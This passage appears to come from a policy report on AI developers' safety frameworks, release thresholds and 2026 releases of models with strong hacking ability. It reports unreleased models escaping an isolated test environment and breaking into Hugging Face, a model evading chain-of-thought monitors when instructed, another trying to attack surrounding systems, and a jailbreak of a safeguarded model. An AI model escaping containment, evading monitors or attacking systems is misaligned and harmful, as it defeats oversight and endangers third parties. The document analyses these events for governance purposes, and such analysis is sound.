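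That criticism seems right. Under the 2023 rules, testers could in principle rerun the same tests on the model with its safeguards in place and see which level it reached. The phrase "sufficiently minimize" comes with no defined levels, so two careful reviewers could disagree about whether a release had met that standard.

But the revision tightened the critical threshold for hacking. thezvi had complained in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the critical thresholds of 2023 seemed too high. A model could reach the one for hacking in two ways. The first was to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", which no tester could establish. The second was to carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target given only a goal. OpenAI kept the second but changed "all" to "many" in the first, which made the threshold easier to reach, and one of its models reached it in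 2026.

### Persuasion leaves the list and partly returns

The persuasion category in OpenAI's 2023 framework was the closest to the fears about GPT-2. A model rated medium could write text as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece, which OpenAI expected would help biased journalists, scammers and phishers. A model rated high could be as persuasive as someone capable of changing a whole country's politics, and one rated critical could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI rated o3-mini medium for persuasion in January 2025. A high rating would have blocked its release until safeguards reduced the risk.

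Three months later, OpenAI removed the persuasion category, saying that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It also thought many of the risks needed society-wide solutions, such as labels that record where a picture came from. OpenAI still banned using its products for political campaigning and continued to investigate influence operations. Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought removing the category turned a mandatory test for disinformation into a voluntary one.

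Most influence operations that OpenAI has caught had modest reach, which gives some support to its decision to remove persuasion from its framework. But OpenAI justified the removal with a definition of harm, not with tests showing that the danger was small. That definition would exclude a manipulated election almost automatically, because nobody counts such damage in deaths or dollars. The decision narrowed what the framework covers but did not change the estimate of the risk. It also removed the test that would have given early warning if models became much more persuasive than people.

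Google DeepMind moved the other way and added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. OpenAI brought its category back in May 2026 in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law. The framework lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, among four kinds of serious risk. It defines three tiers of capability for hacking and for biological weapons but none for manipulation, so no result on a persuasion test would require OpenAI to hold a model back. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release suits this risk better than testing beforehand.

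### Rivals' releases and the promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, promised safeguards and set up a system of safety levels. As PC Gamer quotes it, this system implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. The policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments.

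Anthropic made the exception much wider in version 2.0 of its policy, in October 2024. If another developer passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its model would then add little risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own framework might depend on whether other companies adopted similar measures.

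OpenAI added its version of the clause in April 2025. It may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones, but only after rigorously confirming this. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and remain more protective than the rival. Critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

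Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 50%. If weakening its own safeguards would hardly change the overall risk, the clause would let OpenAI go down to 51%, and a third company with the same clause could do the same. Each company would still have to be more careful than the least careful developer, but that developer would largely determine how much the others could weaken their safeguards. The duty to announce the change is the most useful condition because it lets outsiders see when a company stops applying its original standard. When OpenAI later released its first Critical model, it relied on its own safeguards and didn't cite a rival.

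In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the older policy tied each capability level to the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic recommends to the whole industry from what it will do itself. The company's own plans now consist mainly of a published safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with provision for outside review. TIME reported that Anthropic would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

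Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* described the change as Anthropic "basically giving up on hard commitments" and deciding for itself when benefits exceed risks. He still preferred that Anthropic retreat from its commitments openly rather than break them quietly or change them just before a release.

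People close to the debate disagreed about how much Anthropic had promised. Defenders of the change pointed out that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals did not follow. Critics answered that the policy had read as an unconditional commitment, and that people had relied on it. The texts partly support both sides, since an exception existed from the start but a reader in 2023 would have expected it to apply to a rogue state rather than to ordinary competition.

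Competition explains this revision better than new evidence about danger does. Anthropic did not argue that the models it would once have paused for had turned out to be safe. Its argument might still be correct, since a pause by one company could achieve little, but any developer could make the same argument at any level of risk. The revision gave outsiders more regular information but removed a rule they could hold the company to. The policy also began to change faster. Thirteen months passed between versions 1.0 and 2.0, but by July 2026, less than five months after version 3.0, Anthropic had reached version 3.4. A few weeks after dropping the pledge, Anthropic did restrict a model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations.

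### Thresholds that took effect in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under the stricter safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It had ruled out that earlier models could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It could no longer rule this out for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model could provide such help. The safeguards included classifiers, separate programs that check conversations for dangerous content in real time. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the systems holding the model's weights, which makes theft slower and easier to notice.

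Eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic called the change minor. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, objected to weakening a requirement just before it applied. Even if the new scope was sensible, the timing defeated part of the purpose of writing the standard in advance.

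OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. It rated the agent High in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm, and released it with extra monitoring and refusals. OpenAI has since said that it generally treats a model as over a threshold if it cannot rule out that the model has crossed it.

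In both cases, the company responded to doubt with more caution, whereas NTIA in 2024 had wanted more evidence before restricting open models. Both companies still released their models to the public. The frameworks allow this because they make release conditional on safeguards. Their success therefore depends on how well the safeguards work, which the companies mostly judged themselves.

### The Astra pause

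OpenAI's Critical threshold first took effect in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. A few weeks earlier, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking test.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
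|---|---|
| July and August | After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
| 7 August | It announced that Astra might be Critical and paused work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | It reported that its largest planned training run was still on hold and that it would revise its framework |
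| 28 August | It restarted the large run |
| 1 September | It rated Astra Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | It released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the pause delayed research. It also describes a monitoring system that adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it watches. If the system flags a likely violation of an important security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

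It is harder to say how much of this the threshold caused. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the two-week training pause to the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra. The possible Critical rating led to stricter security for work on Astra and wider monitoring of its tool use. OpenAI might have done much of this after the break-in even without a framework, but the framework gave it a public standard and obliged it to respond.

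OpenAI's actions also differed from its written framework. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security that would meet a Critical standard. The framework did not contain such a standard, and OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached that level. On 18 August, eleven days after the warning about Astra, OpenAI was still planning the update. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the existing document dated from 2023. OpenAI wrote new security rules only after it had the model, when it had the strongest incentive to choose ones it could meet, though it could reply that it wrote them quickly and paused the work that fell short of them.

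OpenAI's 2023 framework had used this situation as an example. In it, staff forecast that a model will reach critical hacking ability in six months, training stops until safeguards are in place, and an outside audit confirms them before work resumes. In 2026 OpenAI reached its conclusion about a model that already existed, within days of running the tests. It promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra's capabilities, but it reported restarting the large run based on its own new requirements.

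The evidence that Astra was dangerous was far stronger than anything OpenAI had in 2019. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web-page code. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. It also attacked a well-protected browser, escaped the sandbox meant to contain hostile code, and ran commands on the computer.

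OpenAI's evidence about safeguards was good but less conclusive. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to get round its refusals, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). The true risk should be lower, because attempts are not independent and classifiers and account monitoring back up the refusals. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, without the usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did.

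OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra had become harder to monitor. It was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. This weakened one of the safeguards OpenAI was adding for the release. OpenAI noted that Astra rarely misbehaved unless told to, and called for ways to check models without relying on their written reasoning.

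OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to organisations in its Daybreak Access programme, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were due to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI initially limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged this would also obstruct some legitimate work to fix security weaknesses.

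OpenAI released Astra, its first Critical model, 27 days after the warning. It had spent nine months releasing GPT-2, which could not reliably write a coherent news story. The two delays are not directly comparable, because OpenAI could monitor or withdraw Astra after release but not GPT-2. Still, the 2023 rules barred further development of a Critical model until safeguards lowered its risk by a level, so someone who read them at the time would probably have expected a longer wait.

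### Testing times and late reports

A threshold's usefulness depends on the tests that detect when a model has crossed it, and several reports suggest that companies gave testers less time after GPT-4. The Decoder noted in April 2025 that OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework followed reports of much shorter safety reviews at the company. The Financial Times had reported that month that some staff and outside testers were getting days for testing, down from months, and that some testers of OpenAI's o3 had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

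Suppose testers take 60 days on average to find a hidden ability, and their chance of finding it is the same each day. They would find it about 95% of the time in 180 days, but only about 11% of the time in seven days (1 − e^(−7/60)). More testers or better tools would raise the seven-day figure, and OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient. But automated tests are poor at discovering new abilities, and that discovery took two months with GPT-4.

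Some companies also published safety results only after releasing the model. OpenAI launched its research tool deep research on 2 February 2025 and published the system card on 25 February. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published a first report on it about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. People could use all three before outsiders could check the reasons for releasing them. By contrast, OpenAI described Astra's main safeguards two days before release and published its safety overview on the day of release.

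The 2023 framework gave a dedicated Preparedness team the job of running tests, forecasting risks and reporting every month. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the Financial Times reported the team's disbandment in July 2026, shortly before the Astra warning. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### From promises to outside rules

Until recently, a company that broke its framework faced mainly embarrassment. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. They may still change the framework, including its capability thresholds, but they must publish the change and their reasons within 30 days.

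The law also sets a much lower threshold for serious harm than OpenAI had chosen for itself. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to comply with the law, covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its own decisions, so it now uses both thresholds.

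European regulators have stronger powers. The Next Web reported that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore overrule a company's judgement that its safeguards are sufficient, though it had not done so by early December.

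In the United States, outside control is still mostly voluntary. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, agreeing to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters reported that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies are to choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. The accord would still restore something like the independent audits that OpenAI promised in 2023 and made optional in 2025.

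Congress is considering rules that would take the final decision on release away from the companies. According to Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet*, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Two other proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the draft SAFE AI Act, would also let the government block dangerous models. None of the three had become law by 4 December 2026, so an American developer could still decide that a model over its own highest threshold was safe enough to release.

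## Restricted and open releases of models with strong hacking ability in 2026

Until 2026, companies with safety frameworks mostly tested a new model, added safeguards and released it to the public. Anthropic departed from this practice on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it to only about 50 organisations. The model was general-purpose but unusually good at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. The Decoder noted that OpenAI would soon have a strong new model, and that its release would show whether restricted release was becoming the norm.

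| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| Early June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public (Fable 5), vetted organisations (Mythos 5) |
| 12 June | Anthropic shuts off both after a US export order | Access suspended |
| 16 June | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2 | Anyone, as a download |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 but delays the weights | Selected security partners |
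| 28 August | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights | Anyone, as a download |

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. The eleven named partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got access to check important software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. It wanted the partners to find and fix flaws before hostile groups or individuals had an equally capable model.

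Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model first, then release models like Mythos widely once the safeguards worked. OpenAI had used the same kind of staged release for GPT-3. Anthropic's delay had a more specific purpose than OpenAI's delay of GPT-2 in 2019, which was mainly meant to give the field time to discuss the implications. In 2026 Anthropic gave named companies a tool and a specific task to use it for.

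### The evidence in 2026 and in 2019

Anthropic said Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, and an automated testing tool had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it.

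Mythos Preview was also much better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at exploiting flaws. In a test on the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. In another test, on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten up-to-date targets, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

These were Anthropic's own results, but tests by the UK government's AISI soon supported them. AISI has models break into simulated company networks step by step. One network, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts in May. It also completed a second network, which no model had completed before, in three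 of ten. Ho (2026) compiled the public evidence for Epoch AI in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and put the model about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in hacking ability.

| | GPT-2, February 2019 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main fear | Misleading news, impersonation, spam | Attacks on widely used software |
| Evidence at the announcement | Selected samples and a list of imagined uses | Thousands of real flaws and working attacks in tests |
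| Outside tests | Partner studies over the following months | Government tests within weeks |
| Time until anyone could download a comparable model | About six months | 143 days, judging by two tests |

The evidence in 2026 was better than in 2019 partly because software flaws are easier to check than the effects of persuasive text. Once a developer has fixed a flaw, outsiders can examine the old code to see whether the flaw was real. Nobody could check in this way whether GPT-2's articles would mislead voters. The Decoder quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, who had seen AI-written security reports change within about a month from obvious rubbish to real findings. His observation concerns AI in general, but he had no stake in selling Mythos.

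But like OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, Anthropic's tests measured ability and not harm, which would also have depended on how fast defenders responded.

### Reasons to doubt the restriction

When a company calls its product too dangerous to sell, the claim also advertises the product. Willison thought this was a great way to build buzz, but he expected Anthropic's caution to be warranted. Techdirt placed the announcement somewhere between marketing hype and appropriate caution, and had heard from people in the industry that the model was useful but not magical.

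Serving the model also seems to have been expensive. After their free credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens. *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, an April post on Interconnects by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, put this at five times the price of Opus. A developer with too few processors might limit its customers even if it weren't worried about hacking. Anthropic's behaviour doesn't show which motive it had, because it would have restricted access under either.

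Another doubt was whether the restriction withheld anything people could not already get. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted in June that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without such models, and that the security company Aisle reported beating Mythos on several tests with its own system. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a more exact comparison because the US agency tested Mythos Preview and OpenAI's public model GPT-5.5 under the same conditions. On a set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% and Mythos Preview 65.6%, a difference within the margin of error. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working attack, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%.

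So the doubt was justified for solving puzzles but not for building attacks. CAISI had also switched off the separate filters that protect the public version of GPT-5.5, so ordinary users could do less with it than these scores suggest.

Interconnects reports that a group on the chat platform Discord gained unauthorised access to Mythos while Anthropic was still limiting it to its first partners. Lambert concluded that hosted models should in principle be more secure than downloadable ones, but that nobody had yet demonstrated it. He added that a company with a truly dangerous model should not put it behind an API at all. That goes too far, since a host can close a stolen account but cannot recall stolen weights. Still, access is hard to control across 50 organisations with thousands of employees.

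### Fable 5 and the export order

OpenAI followed Anthropic with a similar approach for GPT-5.4-Cyber. In June it made the successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and less likely to refuse requests. Axios reports that this version beat Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key tests. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that both companies required organisations to register for their strongest hacking models. OpenAI later limited GPT-6 Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group as well. Anthropic's exception thus became something like a norm among the leading American companies, at least for hacking ability.

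In early June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to vetted organisations and Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, to everyone. If Fable 5's safeguards detected signs that a user might be planning harm, the system passed the request to a weaker Opus model. The public release came about two months after the Mythos announcement, compared with nine months for GPT-2.

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic shut off access to both models after the Trump administration placed export controls on them. Techdirt reports that a jailbreak prompted the controls, and that the government learned of it from Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors and a Glasswing partner. The government therefore treated one failure of the safeguards as a reason to restrict the product, whereas no government had stepped in when users got past ChatGPT's refusals in 2022.

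Joshua Saxe, a security researcher who started the team at Meta that tested models for hacking ability, criticised the order. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, he argues that tighter rules, added guardrails and passing questions to weaker models also hold back start-ups and independent researchers who work for defenders. The large Glasswing partners had access to Mythos anyway, so the restrictions mostly hindered people outside the programme.

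The order seems to have been short-lived. *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, a commentary from early July, said the episode might show that the government could act quickly on a risk and back off just as quickly once the concern had eased. It suggested that Anthropic could first limit such a model to Glasswing, then open it to all security teams as important software became safer, and finally release it to the public. Access would then depend on how secure the world's software was, as well as on the model. In November Anthropic split its next generation the same way, putting Fable 5.2 on general sale and limiting Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations.

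### How close the open models came

Four days after Anthropic shut off Fable 5, Z.ai published GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described its ability to work independently as rivalling that of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, at about half the running cost. CAISI rated it lower, judging it probably the best open model for hacking at its release but only about as good as Opus 4.6 from February. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, far below Mythos Preview. It refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused in ten tasks where CAISI asked it to build attacks without stating a malicious purpose.

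AISI reached a similar result using a different method. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks and found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as models released four months earlier. In the simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released just under seven months earlier. AISI trusted the second result less because it came from few networks. AISI's range of four to seven months comes from these two comparisons.

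But GLM-5.2 stalled around step 11 of 32 in "The Last Ones", which the newer Mythos Preview had completed several times. The four-to-seven-month lag described how quickly open models had caught up with ordinary progress, and AISI warned that this lag did not predict whether they would match the sudden jump in April. In early August, Epoch AI still considered open models short of that level, and access to it depended on programmes run by Anthropic and OpenAI.

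Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026), the company had trained the model specifically to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai judged the model so capable that it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards and gave selected security partners access.

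Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported Z.ai's scores. The table lists them beside earlier results from Anthropic and CAISI. CyberGym measures how well a model finds and confirms known flaws.

| Model | Access | CyberGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February | Public, hosted | 66.6% | – |
| Mythos Preview, April | About 50 organisations | 83.1% | 57.2% |
| Mythos 5, June | Vetted organisations | 83.8% | 78.0% |
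| GLM-5.2, June | Free download | – | 21.4% |
| GLM-5.3, August | Free download after two weeks | 84.5% | 54.4% |

On both tests, GLM-5.3 scored close to April's Mythos Preview. The ExploitBench comparison is rough because CAISI ran its own version of the test for Mythos Preview and GLM-5.2. It still suggests that 143 days after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, a freely downloadable model had reached roughly the same level. Mythos 5 remained well ahead at building attacks, so restricting it still kept some of that ability from the public.

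GLM-5.3 also undid the argument that few criminals could afford to run a model like Mythos even if somebody published its weights. In April, Lambert had guessed that Mythos might have about eight trillion parameters and need around 100 high-end processors, costing some $10,000 a day. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, a twenty-fifth as many, so in proportion it would need about four of the same processors and cost about $400 a day. The actual cost would be somewhat higher because a model needs spare memory, but many criminal groups could still afford it.

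The release of GLM-5.3 followed the norm only in part. Z.ai is beyond the reach of most American pressure and competes with companies that had just restricted their models, yet it accepted that a model this good at hacking should be delayed and go to trusted users first. But the delay lasted two weeks, and defenders in large organisations can take longer than that to install a single important update. The release that followed cannot be reversed.

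### Whether restriction protects anyone

Critics of restriction argued that it weakened defenders more than attackers. Saxe (2026) gave the fullest version of this argument in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*. Saxe argued that defenders outnumber attackers, have more processors, and control the software, so they can check it with AI before they release it. In Saxe's view, skilled attackers could already break into almost any organisation without AI. They would also avoid hosted models because staff watch for abuse, and would use open models because they can remove the refusals. Saxe concluded that developers should make their best hosted models widely available, with monitoring, so that defenders have better tools than attackers.

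The argument shows convincingly who loses access under a restriction, but it relies on defenders acting quickly. Saxe himself wrote that what matters is who adopts the new abilities and how fast. A company can use AI to find a flaw in an afternoon, but its customers may run the old version for years. Saxe also supported publishing more American open models, which is hard to reconcile with another of his posts, *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. There he describes how criminals could use a private model to manage several break-ins at once, with no hosting company to notice. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreed that open models had made it impossible to limit such abilities to well-meaning users. That week the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had urged organisations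 to prepare.

The critics' case grew stronger in July, when unreleased OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment, used a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI did not know for several days. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* points out that closed models caused the attack, that guardrails kept other closed models from helping the defenders, and that an open model did help. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, describes the campaign that followed, in which companies including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta signed a letter urging the government not to ban open weights. OpenAI and Google signed later, but Anthropic did not.

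The incident supports giving defenders tools that work under pressure. It is weaker evidence that open models are safe, because safety advocates drew the opposite lesson. They argued that if closed models could do this in July, open models a few months behind would soon be able to, and users could strip out their refusals. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reported in August that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and that the letter did not address this. GLM-5.3 came out the same month.

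Companies on both sides of this argument had a financial interest in it. Nvidia sells processors to people who run open models, and Anthropic and OpenAI lose customers to those models. When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open models with strong hacking skills three days after the GLM-5.3 announcement, he was also criticising a cheaper rival. jyn.dev's *a year to fix security* acknowledged the financial motive but argued that the warning was correct. It said that after the release of a smaller, cheaper version of GLM-5.3, Glasswing and OpenAI's similar Daybreak programme were running out of time. Finding flaws had become easy, and the hard part was getting the fixes installed. On 27 August, the day before Z.ai published the weights, more than 100 companies had signed a letter warning of a "limited window to strengthen cyber defenses", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic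 and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026).

### "Black October"

The first weeks after the release of GLM-5.3 were quiet, at least in public. In October, companies and volunteer projects disclosed so many critical flaws in common software that people began to call the month "Black October".

The two worst flaws were in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. One let an attacker take over the computer behind a site. In *The Hackening*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reconstructs what happened, mainly from public posts by those involved. Several groups of researchers found the flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed OpenAI model, and told PHP's maintainers, who planned to publish a fix on 21 October. Dan Lorenc, whose team was helping to test the fixes, wrote that his team had independently found one of the flaws by telling a leading model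 little more than to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. The night before the planned date, his team shipped corrected versions, which made the flaws public more than six hours before the official fix.

Many sites shut down or limited their services while they waited, including 4chan, the bookmarking service Pinboard and the explain xkcd wiki. The Internet Archive came under attack and went offline, but returned within a day. Its staff had used Claude to write fixes for old versions of PHP and ran models on their own computers to simulate attacks. Amazon reported that real attackers had been exploiting the flaw since 17 October, four days before the planned disclosure.

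It is not clear how the attackers found the flaw. They may have used a model of their own, open or closed. The information may also have leaked, since news had spread beyond the flaw's discoverers by Friday 16 October, when Lorenc's team heard that something was coming. Mowshowitz adds that the flaw was 14 years old and that somebody had noticed it in 2024 but had not considered it significant.

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) lists other events of that autumn, including a long-standing flaw in GitLab, a platform for storing code, and a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The clearest cases fall into the groups below.

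| Event in 2026 | Who found or used the flaw | AI known to be involved |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July | OpenAI's models, during a test | Closed |
| PHP flaws, October | Researchers | Closed |
| Attacks through PHP, from 17 October | Unidentified attackers | Unknown |
| Firefox flaw, autumn | Researchers at Epoch AI | Open (GLM-5.3) |
| Suspected theft from Binance, October | Unidentified attackers | Unknown |

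Most of what made October alarming was the work of defenders. A rise in disclosures means that people are finding flaws, and attackers can no longer exploit the ones that are fixed. But disclosures also create danger for a time, because attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw.

Closed models did more in these cases than open ones. They found the PHP flaws and carried out the only attack in the table that AI certainly committed. According to a discussion on ChinaTalk, Anthropic, Meta, the testing company Irregular and the UK's AISI are among the organizations that have had incidents similar to the Hugging Face break-in. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames such incidents on faulty test environments that security standards many years old would have prevented. If that is right, restricting who may use a model does not address these incidents, because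 the models escaped from their own developers.

However, the record is biased against closed models. OpenAI can see how people use GPT-5.6 Sol and has a reason to publicise the flaws it finds. Z.ai cannot see what a criminal does with GLM-5.3 on a rented server, and the criminal has a strong incentive to hide it. The lack of a known attack with an open model is therefore only weak evidence that there was none.

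### The April warnings against the autumn

The April warnings varied in how specific they were. Anthropic wrote that such abilities would soon spread and that the fallout "could be severe", but gave no date or measure of severity. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states "it would be an actual disaster". Mowshowitz predicted that attackers would have a way into nearly all software, and wrote, "It would be chaos." In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) was more specific, and expected attackers to exploit more known but unpatched flaws over the following months, which would raise the risk of large disruptions and data breaches in critical infrastructure.

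Chmura's forecast came closest to what happened in October. Attackers exploited a serious, already noticed flaw in very common software, but this did not cause the disruption to critical infrastructure that she feared. Websites went offline, most of them briefly and many because their operators took them down, while power and water supplies kept running. Mowshowitz's "chaos" fairly describes the night of the PHP disclosure but is too strong for the whole month. The disaster Wiblin described has not happened, although he was talking about Mythos itself, which stayed mostly in the hands of its intended users.

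Mowshowitz compared the outcome with the year 2000, when programmers fixed date errors in time and many people later concluded that the danger had been imaginary. He thought October could have gone very badly without that night's work. The comparison is reasonable, but anyone could use it to defend any warning. It is useful here only because there is a record of the repairs, including named flaws, known attacks and sites that had to be rebuilt.

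In December, Leiserson (2026) told two House subcommittees in *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* that the country needed leadership from Congress to "weather the coming storm", citing three recent incidents and an outage.

### Whether an open Mythos would have been fine

Lambert has tried harder than most to check the April warnings and his own replies to them. In his April post on Interconnects, he grouped the alarm over Mythos with those over GPT-2 and GPT-4, which had passed. He thought a delay of six to 18 months between closed and open models was a good balance, and he did not expect an open-weight Mythos in 2026. But he considered hacking a more tangible danger than those raised in the earlier alarms, and admitted that he did not know how bad the state of the world's software was.

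On 6 October, 39 days after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, he returned to the subject in a post that Interconnects lists as *The Cyber Risk Discourse is Broken*. He argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the ability people feared in April, with little public sign of change. If Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, he wrote, "the world would have been more or less fine". He thought there would have been more attacks, but called this an acceleration rather than a step change in risk. He also pointed out that people who warned about open models had made a falsifiable prediction.

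If GLM-5.3 was the open equivalent of Mythos, his own forecast was also wrong. The model arrived in under five months, sooner than the shortest delay he had considered healthy.

The PHP disclosure came 15 days later. On 25 October, in the podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, Lambert and his colleague Florian Brand asked whether they had been wrong and why security experts discussed the events so differently from AI experts. On 30 October Lambert published a partial retreat, saying he still largely stood by the earlier post but was "nervous about it". He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software, and he thought he should have given more credit to people in AI safety who had described the danger in measured terms.

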